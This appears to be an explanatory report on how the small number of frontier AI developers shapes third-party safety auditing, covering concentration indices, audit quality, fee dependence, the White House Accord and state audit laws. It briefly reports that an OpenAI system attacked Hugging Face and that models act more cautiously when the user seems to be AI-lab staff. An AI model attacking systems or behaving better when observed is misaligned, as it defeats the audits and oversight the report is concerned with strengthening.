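# Market concentration and third-party AI auditing: how a small number of large developers affects auditors and risk

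## What market concentration and third-party auditing mean

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It matters for AI safety because a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and governments and customers increasingly look to outside auditors to check those companies' safety work. In September 2026, six companies promised outside audits under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An auditor has few possible clients, so losing one may cost it much of its income. Developers are also racing to release new models, and audits take time. Whether having so few developers makes audits less honest or AI more dangerous depends partly on how those terms are defined.

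### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI): take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five developers hold 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent of a market. The index is then

35² + 30² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,650.

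A market of *n* equal firms has an HHI of 10,000/*n*, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Here that number is about 3.8, although the market has five firms. It is lower than five because the HHI squares market shares, so the largest firm contributes nearly half of the index and the smallest less than one percent. The HHI is therefore a good guide to how much larger the leading firms are than the rest, but it doesn't reliably show how many small firms exist.

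In the United States, the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classifies a market as "highly concentrated" if its index is above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms (2,000) meets that definition, but one split equally among six (1,667) does not. In a highly concentrated market, a merger is presumed to harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger of firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent raises the index by 2*ab*, so the two smallest developers in the example could merge without triggering the presumption, since 2 × 10 × 5 is exactly 100. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the guideline in 2023 as part of a joint set. The FTC confirmed in February 2025 that the set remains in effect, and *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that the agency uses it for AI mergers.

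The 1,800 threshold is a convention for judging competition between sellers. The 2010 guidelines set it at 2,500, and the agencies later returned to the older, lower figure. Nobody derived it from the behaviour of auditors or the risk of an AI accident, and nothing special happens to an auditor when the number of possible clients falls from six to five.

### Which market?

For AI, the index can range from under 500 to over 5,000, depending on the market chosen. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* gives each company's share of revenue from large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and of monthly users for the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply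 chain, reports indices for the organisations that produce frontier models and for their home countries. Squaring and adding the shares from Counterpoint and Epoch gives the first three figures below; the last two come from *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Measure | Period | HHI | Equivalent number of equals | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from language models | Q1 2026 | about 2,075 | 4.8 firms | Counterpoint Research |
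| Monthly users | Q1 2026 | about 1,600 | 6.2 firms | Counterpoint Research |
| Computing power, among five developers only | December 2025 | about 2,220 | 4.5 firms | Epoch AI |
| Frontier models, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 firms | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Frontier models, by country | 2026, to July | about 5,539 | 1.8 countries | *Artificial Intelligence* |

Under the US guideline, the market is highly concentrated by revenue but not by users. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took 31.4 percent of revenue with 65 million monthly users, while Meta took 1.4 percent with a billion users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was large on both counts. User numbers matter for safety because a fault in one popular model can reach all of its users at once, but they are imprecise, since someone who uses three services counts three times. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot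 April 2026* (2026) puts Meta at 1.2 billion users by April and OpenAI and Google at a billion each, which barely changes the index. The narrower market for AI assistants is highly concentrated even by users. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* puts ChatGPT's share of those users just below 50 percent, and any single share above about 42 percent lifts the index past 1,800 on its own.

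Revenue has changed quickly since the spring. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at a reported $65 billion a year by the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, in a generative AI market of between $175 billion and $200 billion. Every other company that mainly develops models earned less than $1 billion. A concentration index covering only these developers, and so leaving out Google, Microsoft and Meta, would therefore be around 5,000, the score for a market split equally between two firms. The revenue figures slightly overstate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI because, when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share.

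The computing figure covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together they add only about 325 points to a concentration index when their shares are based on Epoch's central estimate of the chips then in operation. Ownership is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use.

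The most useful number for auditing is probably how many firms can train a frontier model, but nobody has an exact count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This generous definition includes several Chinese developers with little revenue. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document on how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Five to twelve firms seems a fair range. The index of 490 suggests about twenty, but it comes from a broad sample of models, with 164 in 2025 alone, and doesn't account for how many people use each one. The country figure for 2026 is based on only 23 models.

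### Why frontier development concentrates

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and the cost has grown fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that a frontier training run cost about $100 million, that models then in development would cost about $1 billion, and that runs of $5–10 billion would follow by 2025–2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which recounts the forecast, also cites an academic estimate that costs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Total computing bills, which also cover serving customers, are larger still. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

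Few newcomers can raise such sums. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. Chips are scarce as well as expensive, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a company with a global cloud platform can reserve them for itself and build its model into software that people already use. Even a well-funded developer may end up supplying a rival. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI values the deal, which also covers part of Colossus 2, at up to $15 billion a year. Skilled researchers are scarce too. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety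 Risks*, cites a report that Meta hired an engineer from Apple with a pay package of over $200 million.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, are the main force against market concentration. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese developers combined permissive licences with prices far below those of American rivals. American businesses have responded, though slowly. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending data from the payments company Ramp showing that, among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve such models rose from 4.5 percent in January 2026 to 6.1 percent in July.

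*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that each extra dollar spent on training now buys less of a lead over open competitors. Measurements only partly support this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Epoch AI later estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A lag of a few months is short enough to give buyers a real alternative, but new capabilities, and any dangers that come with them, still appear first at a few firms.

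### What counts as a third-party audit

In a third-party audit, an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer examines the developer's systems or safety practices. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues also require the auditor to have deep access to non-public information, verify the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying means checking whether a specific statement is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the company that runs it. The audit covers the company as well as the model, including how well the company protects its models from theft, what it does with systems it never releases, and how it makes decisions about safety.

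Developers also test their own models, often extensively. Their staff know the systems best and have full access to them, but the company also wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues note that safety teams face pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Government testing avoids that conflict. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. These agencies are third parties, but they are publicly funded, so a developer cannot threaten to take its fees elsewhere, and the economics of paid auditing does not directly apply to them.

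A capability benchmark, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, is much narrower than an audit. It can show that a model answers difficult chemistry questions, which an auditor may well use as evidence, but not whether the developer has adequate safeguards against someone using those answers to do harm.

Audits differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and think the top two are not yet feasible.

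### Audit quality

The standard definition of audit quality comes from financial accounting. Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), defined it as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In AI auditing the breach becomes a serious safety problem, and the definition splits into two factors:

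audit quality = P(find the problem) × P(report it, once found).

Suppose an auditor has a 0.6 chance of finding a serious problem and, having found it, a 0.5 chance of reporting it. Audit quality is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so seven in ten serious problems never reach the audit report. (These numbers, like those in the next paragraph, are illustrative.) The chance of finding a problem depends on skill, time and access, while the chance of reporting it depends on independence, which fees and the fear of losing a client can weaken. Because the two chances are multiplied, audit quality is low whenever either is low, and it is zero for an auditor who finds every problem but reports none.

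Under this definition, a clean report is stronger evidence that a developer has no serious problem when audit quality is higher. If one developer in five has a serious problem and auditors never raise false alarms, a clean report from an audit with a quality of 0.3 lowers the chance of a problem from 20 percent to about 15 percent (0.14 / 0.94). With a quality of 0.9, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Both reports look the same to an outsider, who rarely learns how good the auditor was.

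### Developers, clients and available auditors

"Few firms" can refer to three numbers. The first is the number of developers in the market, which the HHI summarises and which affects how hard they race. The second is the number of clients an auditor has, which largely determines fee dependence, the share of the auditor's income that comes from a single client. The third is the number of auditors available to a developer, which determines how easily it can engage in audit shopping, choosing the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

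Market concentration, auditors' dependence on their clients, and developers' choice of auditors can change separately. Suppose six developers of equal size pay equal fees to auditors with no other income. If one auditor serves all six, no developer can shop around, and losing a client costs the auditor a sixth of its income. If six auditors serve one developer each, every auditor depends entirely on its client, and every developer has five other auditors it could turn to. The developers' HHI is 1,667 in both cases. Income from outside AI also makes an auditor less dependent on any one developer. A large testing company with thousands of clients might lose little income if its only frontier developer left.

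A merger between developers raises market concentration, as measured by the HHI, but it changes an auditor's fee dependence only if the auditor serves at least one of them. If an auditor earns a third of its fees from each of three clients and two of them merge, the combined company may account for two thirds of its fees. If the auditor served neither company, its fee dependence stays the same.

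## Who audits the leading AI developers and who pays

Some of the best-known evaluators of frontier AI are nonprofits or government institutes that take no money from the companies they examine, so they do not depend on developers' fees. A market for paid audits is now forming. Six companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, Illinois has made annual audits compulsory for frontier developers, and consulting and cybersecurity firms want the work.

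### The current evaluators

One of the most extensive arrangements so far is between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year, and in October a METR team began to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic chose METR, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

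The right to publish has limits under the scheme Amodei proposed in a September essay. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a developer who reserves any right to redact has already failed on safety. That seems too strong, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help people exploit them. But "proprietary" can cover almost anything inside a company, and under these terms Anthropic decides what it covers.

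METR also investigated an incident earlier in 2026 in which an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but that some White House officials and AI executives still consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where many of the people able to evaluate a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. An evaluator that refuses fees can still have these ties, and a developer can still withdraw its access.

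In late 2024 the publicly funded UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results themselves. Apollo Research, a British evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, also tested o1 and later an early version of Claude Opus 4. In both cases the developer summarised Apollo's findings in its own release documents, so the two tests of o1 differed in who controlled publication.

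Outsiders know little about the terms of most other private evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of a favourable evaluation therefore often can't tell whether the evaluator chose the tests or whether the developer withheld anything.

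### What access buys

Access mainly raises the first factor in audit quality, the chance of finding a problem. Chiodo argues that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million files are no more useful than none if nobody explains them. But time spent with a company's staff may lower the second factor, the chance that auditors report what they find. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offered measurements, and nobody has yet compared embedded AI evaluators with outside ones.

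Models may also react to an auditor. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. An embedded auditor who works through an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

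In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for describing how much an audit can establish. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. By AAL-4, verification is continuous. Brundage and colleagues think audits of frontier AI should start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2.

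METR's new access at Anthropic began nine months after that proposal. It may bring the best practice from AAL-1 closer to AAL-2, though that would also depend on whether METR examines matters such as information security and internal decision-making as well as models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer updates its model or the software around it, so they want each report to list the conditions under which its findings hold.

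### The White House Accord

President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, lists the same six companies. Five of them are the large developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

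The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
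4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which raises antitrust questions because they are competitors.

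The September text had no dates. The companies later agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal monitoring team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

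The order of these dates is awkward for auditors because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to check, and the company writes those standards itself. The wording of the third layer adds to the difficulty because the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. A weak control can meet that test, and so can a company that runs every test it planned but planned too few. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, the auditor would also compare the company's practices with outside standards.

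The four layers also do not include a promise to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public may learn only what the company or the auditor chooses to release.

### What counts as independent

The Accord's third layer uses the word "independent" without defining it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because the text doesn't settle who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, accepts a narrow scope, tests the controls and then issues a favourable report. Nothing in the four layers rules this out. One developer could keep its promise with a thorough audit and another with a superficial one, and customers would struggle to tell the difference.

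Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her proposals call for some caution because firms like hers would gain from them and accreditation can keep out capable newcomers, but readers can check her description of the gap against the Accord's wording. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), whose author has a similar stake, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from careless rivals who undercut them.

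A more detailed definition of independence appeared eleven days before the Accord. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, more than 100 researchers and practitioners set out five conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier companies:

- **Independence.** Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and accepts no payment that is contingent on its findings.
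- **Several evaluators.** Each company should use more than one organisation, across different areas of risk, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, evidence and terms of access. Redaction is time-limited and only protects critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
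- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not punish unflattering conclusions through lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people who run or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity. The evaluators stand to gain from a rule that companies should hire several of them, just as Desai does from accreditation. AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, already puts parts of the letter into practical form, and the letter cites the same three organisations as early adopters.

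Anthropic's criteria overlap with the first condition, since the company wants evaluators who hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of Accenture may be harder to reconcile with the letter's rule on other business, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Claude.

The letter allows a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, as long as the fee doesn't vary with the findings. But the evaluator may still worry that it will lose next year's contract if its report is harsh, so the fourth condition, on funding, matters as much as the first. The signatories don't specify where that funding would come from.

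### Laws and bills

The Accord leaves each company to find its own auditor, as do most of the legal proposals. The leading proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers against set safety outcomes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea, which she called "regulatory markets", Dean Ball argued for a version of it, and the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, while private verifiers are closer to the technology and have to compete. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, objects that under the current proposals developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It recommends mandatory liability insurance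 instead.

| Route | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | The developer | Six signatories |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The largest frontier developers |
| Connecticut pilot | Law, enacted spring 2026 | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Those that seek certification |
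| Illinois SB 315 | Law, enacted 2026 | The developer arranges the audit | Frontier developers |
| California SB 813, liability version | Failed, according to AI Frontiers | The developer, from accredited bodies | Those that want protection from lawsuits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The developer | Signatories with the most capable models |

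The FRONTIER Act would have the widest effect in the United States. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. A developer could still choose its IVO, but it could no longer keep a bad result private, because the IVO would report to federal overseers.

Connecticut's pilot gives companies a legal incentive to be audited. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a certificate from one would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. The cap limits audit shopping, but a developer unhappy with one IVO could still try up to four others.

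Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes SB 315 as requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can threaten to stop being audited if an auditor is critical, whereas in Illinois it can only threaten to look for a different auditor. The publication rules also give outsiders access to results that the Accord doesn't promise.

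Accounts differ on what California's SB 813 contained and whether it passed. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed, and says it would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The Transparency Coalition lists SB 813 among the measures enacted in 2026 and describes a milder text, under which a state agency would convene working groups on standards for IVOs. The two may be describing different versions of the bill. The coalition also lists a companion measure, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering AI audits. Under Virginia's HB 797, a state commission is to recommend how to license IVOs, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

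In Europe, developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, and for a developer that searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could apply often where auditors are scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

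The number of companies that the American laws and bills cover depends on legal thresholds, since none of the laws or bills names specific companies. That number will probably be close to the five to twelve firms at the frontier.

### How many clients and how many auditors

The Accord creates six potential clients for auditors, five of which matter to them mainly because they develop frontier models. Compulsory audits could raise the number of potential clients to about a dozen, but not much further unless legislators extend the requirement to smaller developers.

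Nobody has published a reliable count of auditors who could do this work. Among private organisations, METR, SecureBio, Transluce and Apollo Research have experience testing frontier models, and Accenture has begun to evaluate Anthropic. That makes about five private organisations, plus the two government institutes, which don't sell audits. Other firms could join them, including Schellman and A-LIGN, which audit technology companies, and the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, recently partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a standard examination of a company's controls together with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. These firms know how to check controls and evidence, but Desai points out that such experience doesn't automatically qualify anyone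 to assess every part of an AI system.

Staff may be the tighter limit on auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. Auditors compete with developers for these experts.

A rough calculation shows how thin the market is. If each of the six signatories engaged three evaluators, as Anthropic has done, and the five private organisations shared the work equally, each organisation would have three or four of the 18 engagements. If every engagement paid the same fee and the evaluators had no other income, each client would provide between a quarter and a third of an evaluator's revenue. METR would be an exception while it refuses developers' money, but it would need donors or governments to pay for a much larger staff.

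## How having few clients changes an auditor's incentives

When only a handful of developers exist, almost every client provides a large share of an auditor's income, so an auditor that reports a serious safety problem could lose much of its income. This is the main reason to expect market concentration to make auditors lenient. Evidence from other markets is mixed. Credit rating agencies favoured the customers that gave them the most business, but large accounting firms in the 1990s were stricter with their most important clients. How easily a client can switch auditors seems to matter at least as much as how many clients an auditor has.

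### The argument from fees

Auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, trace the argument that this dependence can bias audit reports to DeAngelo's 1981 paper on audit quality. DeAngelo described an auditor and its client as a bilateral monopoly, in which each side would find the other costly to replace, so the auditor has a reason to report favourably and keep the client. In 1978 a commission of the American accountants' professional body had concluded that auditors could not be completely independent in practice while clients hired and paid them.

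The argument also depends on adverse reports driving clients away, and there is evidence that they do. In financial auditing, a "going concern" report warns that a company may not survive another year. Reynolds and Francis cite research showing that companies that receive one change auditors more often. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found that New York motorists whose cars failed an emissions test were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

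An auditor with three clients that pay equal fees loses a third of its income when one leaves, compared with 5 percent for an auditor with 20 such clients. DeAngelo concluded that large accounting firms should be more independent than small ones because they rely less on any single client. This argument doesn't apply to a nonprofit such as METR, but developers can still threaten to withdraw its access.

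An honest report can cost an auditor revenue, but whether the auditor hides a problem also depends on what it would lose if someone found out.

### When honesty pays

A simple calculation compares the two costs. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who pay equal fees, and it has found a serious problem at one of them. If it issues an adverse report, that client leaves with probability *L*, so honesty costs the auditor *L* fees on average. If it issues a false pass, meaning a clean report that it knows to be wrong, the client stays. But with probability *q* someone exposes the false pass, and then all *n* clients leave, so dishonesty costs *qn* fees on average. Honesty pays when *qn* is at least as large as *L*, which gives

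*q* ≥ *L*/*n*.

If *L* is 0.6, for illustration, an auditor with 20 clients does better to be honest when the chance of exposure is at least 3 percent. With three clients, the chance has to be at least 20 percent, and with one client, at least 60 percent. An adverse report puts only one client at risk, but exposure puts all of them at risk, so an auditor with more clients has more to lose from lying.

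When clients are equal in size, each provides 1/*n* of the auditor's fees, so the threshold is *L* times the client's share of fees. The same formula applies to clients of different sizes. If a merger raises one company's share of an auditor's fees from one third to two thirds, the auditor's threshold for reporting a problem at that company doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

The calculation concerns a single decision, but the result barely changes if the auditor is lenient with every client. Suppose, again for illustration, that one client in five has a serious problem and the auditor passes them all. With 20 clients, it issues four false passes, and exposure of any one could end its business. If the exposures are independent, honesty is more profitable when each false pass has at least a 3.1 percent chance of being exposed, compared with 3 percent for a single decision.

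Other assumptions matter more. The calculation assumes that the auditor cares only about fees, though real auditors also have consciences and professional standards. It also assumes that exposure destroys the auditor's whole business. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, lost nearly all its business after its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. The credit rating agencies fared better. The largest ones reached settlements with the US government over their ratings, and *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that these settlements did not prevent rating inflation. If exposure destroys only a share *c* of the auditor's business, the threshold rises to *L*/(*cn*). For an auditor that has three clients and would lose half its business, the threshold is 40 percent instead of 20. Delayed exposure also raises the threshold, because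 income lost years from now is worth less than a fee lost today.

For an AI auditor, *c* depends mostly on outsiders. A developer that wants an easy audit will leave an auditor known for leniency only if governments, insurers or customers stop accepting that auditor's reports. Governments may hesitate to do so while only about five private organisations evaluate frontier models, because disqualifying one would remove about a fifth of the supply.

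Legal liability strengthens an auditor's incentive to be honest. If a court would also make an exposed auditor pay damages worth *D* client fees, the threshold falls to *L*/(*n* + *D*). For an auditor with three clients, damages worth nine fees would cut it from 20 to 5 percent. But a small auditor can't pay more than its assets and insurance will cover, so the threat of a larger claim adds little.

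### When other clients react

So far, the other clients have ignored the adverse report. They may instead decide that the auditor is too strict and leave as well. Suppose that when the criticised client leaves, a fraction *s* of the other *n* − 1 clients follows. Honesty then costs *L*(1 + *s*(*n* − 1)) fees on average, and the condition becomes

*q* ≥ *L*(1 + *s*(*n* − 1))/*n*.

With three clients and *s* = 0.5, one of the other two follows, and the threshold doubles from 20 to 40 percent. The table gives the lowest chance of exposure at which the auditor does better by being honest, with *L* held at 0.6. All the numbers are illustrative.

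| Number of clients | No others follow (*s* = 0) | One in ten follows (*s* = 0.1) | Half follow (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| 6 | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| 12 | 5% | 10.5% | 32.5% |
| 20 | 3% | 8.7% | 31.5% |

If half of the other clients follow, the threshold falls only from 40 percent with three clients to 31.5 percent with 20. It can't fall below 30 percent (*L* times *s*), however many clients the auditor has. Having more clients therefore makes an auditor much more independent only if those clients don't punish strictness together.

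Some evidence suggests that clients follow one another. In *Audit Office Reputation Shocks from Gains and Losses of Major Industry Clients*, Francis and colleagues (2017) studied offices of large accounting firms. Offices that lost a major client lost more clients in the same industry over the next two years, and offices that gained one gained more. The clients that left later may have done so because the office no longer looked like the local expert in their industry, not because it had been strict, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how clients react to adverse reports.

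Frontier developers could easily follow one another, since there are few of them, their staff move between companies, and the six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly. But *s* could also be negative. A developer with good safety practices wants regulators and customers to believe its clean report, and a clean report is more convincing from an auditor that has failed other developers. If an adverse report lost an auditor one client but also brought in new business worth half a fee, the threshold for an auditor with three clients would fall from 20 to 10 percent.

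*Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will default. Agencies want investors to think them credible, but the issuers, who sell the debt and usually pay for the rating, prefer a lenient agency. Frenkel shows that when there are few issuers, an agency may inflate its ratings to build a "double reputation", for credibility among investors and leniency among issuers. An inflated rating helps the agency keep its current fee and also leads issuers to expect leniency next time. Frenkel offers this as an explanation of why agencies inflated ratings for mortgage-backed securities in particular.

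If the model is right, having few clients is a problem whatever the size of each fee. An AI auditor has perhaps a dozen potential clients and could audit the same ones at every major release, so it can benefit from a reputation for leniency, which would be worth little with clients it never saw again. It also needs the public to trust it, because a clean report from a discredited auditor is no use to a developer. The auditor would therefore probably be lenient only on matters that outsiders can't easily check, such as how a company controls the models it uses internally, and it could do this without any explicit deal with the developer.

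### Limits on fee dependence

Accounting rules treat heavy dependence on one client as a warning sign, and several set the threshold at 15 percent of fees. Under the EU's 2014 audit regulation, an auditor that earns more than this share from a "public-interest" client, such as a listed company, bank or insurer, for three years in a row must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. If the share stays above 15 percent, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years. The international ethics code for accountants uses the same threshold for such clients, calling for a review by an outside accountant after two years and normally requiring the auditor to step down after five. Reynolds and Francis describe an Australian standard that suggests 15 percent as a rule of thumb for a single office.

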